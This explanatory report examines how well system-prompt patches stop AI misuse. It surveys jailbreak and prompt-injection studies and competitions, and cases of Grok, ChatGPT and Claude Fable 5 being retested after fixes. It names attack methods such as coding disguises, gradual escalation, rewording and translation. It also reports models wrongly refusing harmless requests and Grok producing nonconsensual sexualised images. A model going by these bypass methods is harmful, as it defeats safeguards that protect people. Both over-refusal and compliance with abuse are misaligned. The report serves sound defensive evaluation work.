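xAI did identify one side effect of making Grok 4.20 better at following system prompts. In an automated audit, the model cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios where the system prompt encouraged it, up from 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. A model that obeys its system prompt more faithfully is easier for an honest business to patch, but also more useful to someone who writes a malicious prompt.

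xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under a broader and regularly updated set of jailbreaks, including some that unfold over several messages. But xAI describes its safeguards as a combination of training, system prompts and filters, so this figure can't be credited to the prompt.

### One safety prompt against eight attacks

Lowet and Kurzeja ran the comparison that the Grok cards lack. Their main tests ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with no system prompt, a safety prompt about misuse, or a prompt summarising Claude's constitution. They used the prompts as baselines for a different defence they were developing, a small add-on to the model's weights or internal activity.

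They tried four static attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence. They also tried one that randomly changed a request, and three in which another model adapted the attack to the target's replies. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Attack | No prompt | Safety prompt | Constitution summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
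| Static: request reworded | 35% | 12% | 24% |
| Static: request disguised as a coding task | 25% | 1% | 3% |
| Static: request placed inside a harmless-looking task | 24% | 4% | 6% |
| Static: public jailbreak templates | 56% | 36% | 13% |
| Up to 75 random variations | 76% | 16% | 32% |
| Adaptive: up to 15 attempts by an attacking model | 44% | 26% | 19% |
| Adaptive: gradual escalation over several messages | 99% | 96% | 99% |
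| Adaptive: conversation steered through related topics | 95% | 90% | 92% |

Both prompts helped against every static attack, and the safety prompt stopped two of them almost completely. Neither prompt made much difference to the two attacks that developed over a conversation. A developer who tested only the coding disguise would have seen attack success fall from 25% to 1% and might have thought the problem was solved.

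The best wording also depended on the attack. The safety prompt did better against rewording, while the constitution summary was stronger against public templates, so a developer who tests prompts against only one kind of attack may choose the wrong one for another.

The researchers then measured the effect of distance by putting up to 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and a jailbreak template. The safety prompts protected the model less as the text grew longer, and eventually the model resisted fewer attacks with a safety prompt than without one. Without a safety prompt, it resisted about 45% of attacks with no added text and 36% with the longest passage.

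Declining attention to the system prompt could explain why its benefit disappears, but not why a prompt would make matters worse. Lowet and Kurzeja don't explain this separately. They ran the test with only one kind of attack, because the added text alone greatly changed how often the others succeeded. The result still suggests that tests in which a short attack directly follows the system prompt may overstate how well the prompt works in real products, where users often paste in long documents.

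The prompts also did little to reduce some unwanted behaviour. In an automated audit, another model played users and tools for up to fifteen turns and tried to draw out problems such as reinforcing a user's delusions or giving in to a user against better judgement. Neither prompt significantly improved behaviour overall. A patch can therefore fail if the conversation leads the model towards the forbidden behaviour, even when nobody wants it. In a separate test of an email assistant with a motive to leak embarrassing information, the constitution summary reduced leaks more than the safety prompt did.

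The three other small models that Lowet and Kurzeja tested gave broadly similar results, with more variation. The largest commercial models follow system prompts more reliably, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to them.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, three of which work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted material, such as a web page, so that the model can tell it apart from its real instructions and ignore any orders in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Both aim to stop prompt injection. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses an automated search to find prompt text that makes known attacks fail.

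AgentDojo's own static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching. The researchers then used an adaptive attack. A language model proposed variations, a program tried them on the defended system and scored the results, and the next round started from the most promising ones. Success rates rose above 95% against both defences. Participants in a contest of more than 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

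RPO did no better. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to write jailbreaks against it, and those jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time. A mathematical search reached 96%. They saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these prompts and without them. Some successful attacks on sandwiching presented the malicious step as one the agent had to take before completing the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against these attacks, because the agent takes the malicious step in order to fulfil that request.

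Training against known attacks failed in the same way, so the weakness is not limited to prompts. One model trained to resist prompt injection had an attack success rate of 2% on static attacks but 96% on adaptive ones.

These attackers had more resources than most real ones. The researchers assumed they had a lot of computing power because the aim was to test whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Some attacks also used scores or internal data that ordinary users of a closed product can't see. A 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of ordinary attackers would succeed. However, the people in the contest had only limited feedback and still broke every defence they faced.

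A public competition in March and April 2025 tested written rules on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. The agents had explicit policies to follow. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 and so could not legally buy a gun. The competition tested the combined effect of the written rules and whatever training the models had received.

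Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. A participant could make several attempts in a session, and 12.7% of sessions were successful. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Attacks in the user's own messages succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read.

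The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. One attack per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These replays were static, but people had developed the attacks by trial and error against similar models, and attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones too. A static test can therefore be demanding if its attacks are recent and strong.

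The competition also found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Developers have since trained newer models more heavily on the instruction hierarchy, so the best current models may fail less often than those tested.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a smaller contest, held in September 2025, in which 217 active players tried 11 challenges. About 98% of them completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. These figures are shares of players, not of attempts. They suggest that almost any motivated player can get past a simple guardrail, but that several layers of defence stop most players, at least within the contest's ten days.

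### Why static and adaptive tests disagree

Suppose the lamp shop collects 100 phrasings that customers have used to get discounts, and writes a patch that stops 99 of them every time. If it tests the patch on the same list, the attack success rate is 1%. But a customer who finds the remaining phrasing can get a discount 100% of the time.

If p(a) is the probability that an attack a works against the patched model, the two tests measure:

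static rate = the average of p(a) over a fixed list of attacks

adaptive rate = the highest p(a) among the attacks that the attacker can find

The shop could lower the static rate to 0.1% by adding 900 more phrasings that the patch already stops, but the adaptive rate would stay at 100%.

Attack success rates on static tests are also low because developers often know the attacks in advance. They may write the patch in response to those attacks, as SplxAI's software does, or choose the draft that does best against them. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Published attacks are also often old, and were designed for other models that lacked the defence.

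Unlike a static attack, an adaptive attack can use the model's replies. If the lamp shop's assistant says it can't offer a discount but can help with delivery, the customer learns what to ask for next.

Adaptive tests can exaggerate the risk from people who copy one jailbreak from the internet and give up when it fails. A static test is a reasonable guide to that risk if it uses the jailbreaks they are likely to copy. When an adaptive test finds no jailbreak that works, the testers may just not have been skilled or persistent enough. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a test can't prove a defence robust.

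Neither kind of test measures how often a patch fails when users aren't trying to get around it. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering people or mentioning goblins needs to test the patch on a sample of ordinary conversations, including long ones.

### Models without prompts and whole systems

Tests of models with no added instructions help put these results in context, as do tests of complete systems with training, prompts and often filters.

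In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report dated 27 May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models without the system prompts or filters of a finished product, so their results describe the trained models before a developer adds a patch. Each model faced 2,006 single messages and several hundred attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The rates are shares of attacks.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
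| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A model's results on single messages do not reliably predict its results in conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the first column, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in the second. Turning on reasoning halved the success of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, which again suggests that reasoning helps a model follow its rules. Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than on single messages. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of messages does not explain all of the difference between the columns.

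In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco had got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and that attack success rates "hit 88%". In Cisco's report, the 88% figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. It covers many kinds of harmful request and does not describe a finished product.

Tests of complete systems often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a range of forbidden requests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini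 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

FAR.AI published this on 29 July, two weeks after xAI reported that jailbreaks worked on only 0.73% of forbidden requests to Grok 4.5. The results are compatible because xAI averaged over a collection of attacks, while FAR.AI was looking for one that worked reliably. For someone who wants help with a weapon, how hard it is to find that one attack matters more than the average success rate.

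The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, but finding them has become harder. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

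These gains apply mainly to the dangers companies have worked hardest on. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that patches a less prominent problem, such as lyrics or insults, probably shouldn't expect as much protection as the same model has against requests about biological weapons.

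In 2026, testers could still jailbreak some models within hours. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's safety report, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some of them within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced those jailbreaks and put measures in place against them.

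FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol with little effort does not contradict this. FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had addressed the reported attacks, and the institute's testers may have had more expertise or better access than FAR.AI's. None of these tests isolates the system prompt, so they can't show whether instructions, training or filters caused the extra hours of work.

### Repeated attempts

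Most published success rates are for a single try, but even a small chance adds up over many tries, as it did for the lamp shop's customers. Suppose a patch cuts the success rate per try from 20% to 2%, and the tries are independent.

| Number of tries | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 35 | More than 99% | 51% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% |

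The patch raises the average number of tries an attacker needs from five to fifty. That is enough to discourage someone who gives up after a few refusals, but it makes little difference to someone who can automate the attempts and run them overnight, unless the developer limits the number of tries or closes the account.

Real tries are not independent, so the chance of success over many tries can be lower or higher than if they were. Suppose the 2% arises because two out of every hundred forbidden requests always succeed and the other 98 never do. An attacker who tried each request a hundred times would still get only 2% of them answered. But one phrasing may work for almost every request, and once somebody posts it online, other people can succeed on their first try.

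If attacks succeeded independently, a model that fails on 20% of behaviours after one attack would fail on about 89% after ten. Replayed attacks from the 2025 competition gave roughly this result, with most models failing on nearly all behaviours after ten attacks. But those ten attacks differed from one another and had all worked before, so they are not comparable to ten random guesses.

Lowet and Kurzeja's tests give a better idea of how much it helps an attacker to learn from the model's replies. With the safety prompt in place, at least one of 75 random variations succeeded for about 16% of requests. If the tries were independent and all requests equally difficult, each try would have only about a 0.2% chance of success. In gradual escalation, the attacking model could read each reply and change its approach after a refusal. It succeeded for 96% of requests, using at most 20 messages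 for each.

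## What happened after live misuse routes were patched?

In the first half of 2026, X, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a fix after people found a way to misuse one of their AI products. Reporters and researchers then retested the products or disputed the fix. Anthropic had retrained a filter. X and OpenAI described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had edited a prompt, so those two cases are evidence about quick fixes in general.

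### Grok's pictures of real people

Around New Year, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

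The users needed no jailbreak, because plain requests worked. xAI's published guidelines told Grok to assume good intent. X first responded by threatening, on 3 January, to suspend anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). That response left Grok unchanged.

X announced restrictions on Grok on 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. Grok's public account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. In places where such pictures are illegal, X also blocked users from generating them through that account or the version of Grok built into X. Only paying subscribers could now create or edit images. X described the editing ban as "technological measures",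 which could mean a prompt edit, a filter or a rule in the surrounding software.

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK then tested Grok, as Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked the chatbot to put the person in a sexual or humiliating pose. They invented a story for each picture in which the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters findings at length, gives the counts:

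| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. An instruction to assume good intent can't explain these results, because the reporters stated their bad intent.

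The reporters ran the first batch within two days of the announcement, so X may still have been introducing the curbs. The second batch, run in late January, avoids that problem. Its lower rate could mean that xAI had improved Grok, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. xAI did not answer questions about any changes.

Reuters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in the same volume, but the chatbot still made them in private. This was mostly a failure of coverage. X's ban on editing applied to the public account, so the reporters got round it by using the chatbot, without disguising their requests. A patch to one product's prompt likewise leaves other products uncovered.

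Across both batches, Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it gave no reply, showed a generic error or made pictures of different, apparently artificial people. The silence and generic errors seem more likely to have come from a filter or a fault than from the model following an instruction, but this is a guess. Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time, so the requests were not especially hard to recognise as inappropriate.

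### ChatGPT's violent images

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI products, twice reported that a small change to a prompt defeated a fix to ChatGPT's image generator.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) covers the earlier case, in which ChatGPT produced sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard found the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard altered the same prompt and again obtained worrying images, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

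In early May, Mindgard examined a popular prompt for making strange or funny pictures. Its researchers changed a word or two, and ChatGPT produced realistic scenes of injury, torture and sexual violence that the prompt had not asked for. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, identifies the model as GPT-5.4.

Mindgard reported the vulnerability to OpenAI in May. In June, after the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", as quoted in GMX's *ChatGPT can generate sexualised and violent images*. The researchers tried again and told the BBC that small changes still produced disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). On 14 July, Mindgard wrote in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*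 that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" and had not changed the model's underlying tendency. That would fit the results, but so would a new prompt line that described the viral request too narrowly. OpenAI has not disclosed which it was. According to its safety documentation, ChatGPT already had a filter on requests and a second model that checked finished pictures. Mindgard's first version had got past both. If the new safeguard only recognised the wording of the request, anything that got past it would still go through the same picture check that had failed before.

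Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and the reports give examples without a success rate. Mindgard found that the same prompt also worked on Grok and informed xAI on 12 June, but received only an automated reply. When Axios tried the prompt for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true if the prompt usually fails, and a success rate would show whether it does.

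This case also makes it harder to separate users who want a behaviour from users who don't. Mindgard was trying to get past the safeguards, but someone who copied an altered version of the prompt from social media might have expected a joke. A narrow fix does protect people who copy the original wording.

OpenAI released a new image model in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model's safeguards have the same basis as the previous version's, with additions for new risks. It is therefore unclear whether the weakness carried over.

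### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to stop people using it for cyber attacks. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

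The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

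Fortune (2026) described this as a security vulnerability that took three simple words to exploit. Moussouris disagreed that it was a bypass. In her view, finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the everyday work of defending software. She argued that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders.

Anthropic's position was close to hers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, called the technique a narrow potential jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

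The lamp shop's rule against discounts was clearly meant to cover a "loyalty adjustment", even though its wording did not. With Fable 5, experts disagreed about whether the safeguards were meant to cover the reworded request. Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got only requests of this probably harmless kind past the filters. If that is right, the two wordings exposed an inconsistency in the safeguards but gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

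Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway, by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report rather than by editing a prompt. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Eighteen days had passed since the order, but some of that time went on talks with the government, so eighteen days is an upper limit on how long the fix took.

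According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. As Moussouris said it would, blocking the behaviour makes the model less useful to people with honest reasons to ask, though Moussouris was wrong that Anthropic could not block it.

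On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported a researcher's claim on X to have broken Fable 5's safeguards again within two days of its return. The site called the claim a rumour. FAR.AI's test later that month found no cheap universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the researcher could still have found a narrower bypass.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how much a successful retest matters, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The pictures from Grok and ChatGPT do not fit the scale well, because the picture itself is the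 harm and the person who makes it needs no further skill.

### How long shared jailbreaks last

Many people who want forbidden answers copy a prompt someone else has posted. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of these jailbreak prompts, posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Most accounts shared them only once, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

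One highly effective jailbreak stayed online for over 240 days. Shen and colleagues tested whether such prompts kept working by trying 55 of them, from the 11 largest families of similar prompts, on three versions of GPT-3.5. They asked each of 390 forbidden questions several times. The table gives the share of attempts that the model answered.

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
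| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column hardly changed. Its values are high because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaigning, which the model usually answered. The jailbreaks worked almost as well after the June update as before it. Most of them failed in November, although the model was no stricter about questions asked without them. It even refused to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks. It is unknown whether the safeguard involved a prompt.

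The researchers then reworded the jailbreaks automatically by translating them into Chinese and back, asking another model to rephrase them, or adding spelling mistakes. The best jailbreak's score recovered from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original prompt's score.

Rewording the jailbreaks brought their average success rate back up to only 27% to 39%, depending on the method, compared with 67% before the update. So the fix kept much of its effect against people who made simple changes, but someone who reworded the best prompt could still succeed almost as often as before.

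In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, partly with the same collection of prompts. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and ran it on later ones. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own verdicts, it missed only 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests.

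These results suggest that new shared jailbreaks mostly resemble old ones. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and were not trying to evade it, so the low miss rates do not cover adaptive attacks.

The nearest modern equivalent comes from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The first two figures suggest that most jailbreaks that work on one model still work on the next, although Hall does not report how many were the same. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. The counts can't be converted into success rates without the size of the catalogue.

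A newer model can be easier to break than an older one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models against two families of attack. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judges called the reply harmful. The success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, which agrees with the direction of Hall's figures, but it was 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Simple persuasion in a single message worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.42% on Fable 5.

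A jailbreak can also stop working without anyone patching it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on a range of models. Only 4.7% of the prompts worked on every model at least nine times in ten, and 6.7% almost never worked on any. Whether the rest worked depended on the model, and, as the title indicates, even models trained the same way differed. When a company replaces a model, some old jailbreaks may therefore stop working by chance, and others that used to fail may start working. Retesting after an update cannot distinguish these chance changes from a deliberate fix unless the company reveals what it changed.

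### Fixes that nobody reports

The public record probably makes fixes look worse than they are. Security companies such as Mindgard and 0DIN attract customers by breaking products, and reporters have little to write about when a patch works. Axios's own failed attempts on Grok became public only because Mindgard's had succeeded.

This kind of selection can badly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose developers make 100 fixes and 80 hold. If the press reports half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes. They might conclude that about 70% of fixes fail, when 20% do.

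There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who find a way round a fix and want to keep using it have good reason to stay quiet, since publicity may prompt another patch. Companies seldom announce such failures either, and many never announce the fix itself.

Shen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing prompts before they knew which would survive. Their result was more favourable to the developer than the news stories are, since 71% of the jailbreaks from the main families fell below a 10% success rate in November 2023. But the result concerned one company's model, which they chose as a case study.

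Even a fair sample of retests would mainly show whether a route still exists, but the harm also depends on how many people use it. Reuters showed that a determined person could still get a sexualised picture of a colleague from Grok in late January. It also found that such pictures no longer flooded Grok's public account, where anybody could see them and copy the request. The curbs may have prevented many thousands of pictures even though they failed most of the reporters' tests. That depends on how many users moved to the private chatbot, which X and xAI have not disclosed.

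## What side effects do prompt patches have?

A system prompt applies to every conversation, so a line written for a few bad requests can change the answers to many harmless ones. The lamp shop's rule against discounts, for example, also stopped its assistant from quoting the January sale price. An added line also gives the model another instruction to follow alongside the rest, puts the name of the forbidden thing into the model's input, and reveals the developer's concern to anyone who obtains the prompt.

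### Refusing harmless requests

In the hedgehog example that comes with Anthropic's September 2026 copyright rule, a parent whose son "loves that little guy" asks for a birthday banner, and Claude refuses. In a note on the example, Anthropic approves of Claude recognising the character from the description alone.

Most parents would consider the banner harmless, but Claude is applying the rule as intended, because Anthropic wrote this case to show how the rule should work. Claude can't know whether a picture will hang in a kitchen or go on sale, and Anthropic apparently prefers that it refuse both. Another rule in the same prompt also prevents Claude from giving some harmless help. Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude may not give precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation, even to help with healthier goals.

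A cautious system prompt can also cause over-refusal by accident. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with such a prompt as the default. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them with the prompt and 14% without it. It did worst on questions that use violent words in safe settings, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, refusing 24 of those 25 questions with the prompt and 15 without it.

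Meta withdrew the prompt as the default. In a notice in its *Llama 2* code repository, Meta gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of what causes false refusals. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta was responding to an early version of their findings and to other criticism. The 14% that remained came from the model's training, which removing a prompt can't change.

A model from the French company Mistral showed the opposite problem. Without a system prompt, it fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it complied with the most dangerous requests in the test. A safety prompt made it safer but raised full refusals of harmless questions to 9.6%.

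A prompt that increases both kinds of refusal may have made the model more cautious without improving its judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, while a lower c means it is more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

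Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Vague prompts named a priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do when unsure. The table shows the average d′ and c for each level. The last two columns show the refusal rates that a model with exactly those averages would have.

| Wording | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
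| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer wording made the models more willing to refuse, but the small changes in d′ could be chance. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If ten out of 1,000 sensitive-sounding requests are harmful, moving from the vague wording to the most detailed one would make the models refuse about 12 more harmless requests and, on average, 0.5 more harmful ones. That could be worthwhile for a rule about weapons but not for one about song lyrics.

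The results come mostly from open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small model classified the replies, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 69% of the final labels.

A patch can ask the model to do something other than refuse. Clarifying questions rose from 32% to 47% of replies when prompts asked for them, and safe alternatives rose from 2.8% to 6.8%. The lamp shop could tell its assistant to quote the current catalogue price and refer any discount request to staff.

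Side effects also depend on how strongly the prompt is worded. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts emphasising safety made the small open model Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless questions. Even the instruction in the paper's title did not make it refuse all of them.

This side effect is much smaller for recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares the same models with no system prompt and with the prompt from Anthropic's own app. The harmless requests in the test touch on sensitive subjects, and both sets of requests cover seven languages.

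| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no prompt | With the app's prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | With the app's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt cut unsafe replies from about one in 19 to one in 213, but made the model refuse about one harmless request in 300. Most developers would accept that trade-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas suggest that the prompt again worked mainly by making the models more willing to refuse. For Opus 5, d′ barely changes (4.9 without the prompt, 4.8 with it), while c falls from 0.67 to 0.21. This calculation is rough because Anthropic counts a safe redirection of a harmful request as a success even if the model doesn't refuse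 outright.

The figures measure the whole prompt, so they can't show which lines cause the extra refusals. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the test includes requests like the hedgehog banner. If the test leaves them out, the prompt could cause many more refusals than 0.34% suggests.

### Too many instructions

Prompts tend to grow because adding a line takes minutes, while showing that an old line is no longer needed takes testing. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured how compliance changes as instructions are added. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words, each counting as one instruction. At 500 instructions, the best of the 20 models tested followed only 68% of them.

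IFScale probably exaggerates the problem for system prompts. All its instructions apply to every report, whereas a rule about song lyrics is irrelevant to most conversations. The models it tested are also more than a year old. But its instructions are simple and never conflict, whereas instructions in real prompts often do.

The order of instructions can also affect how well a model follows them. The models in IFScale tended to follow instructions that came earlier in the list more often, so they would be less likely to follow a patch at the end of a long prompt. Anthropic noticed the reverse in its older models, which sometimes gave more weight to instructions near the end of their input. A developer therefore has to test where a new line works best with a particular model.

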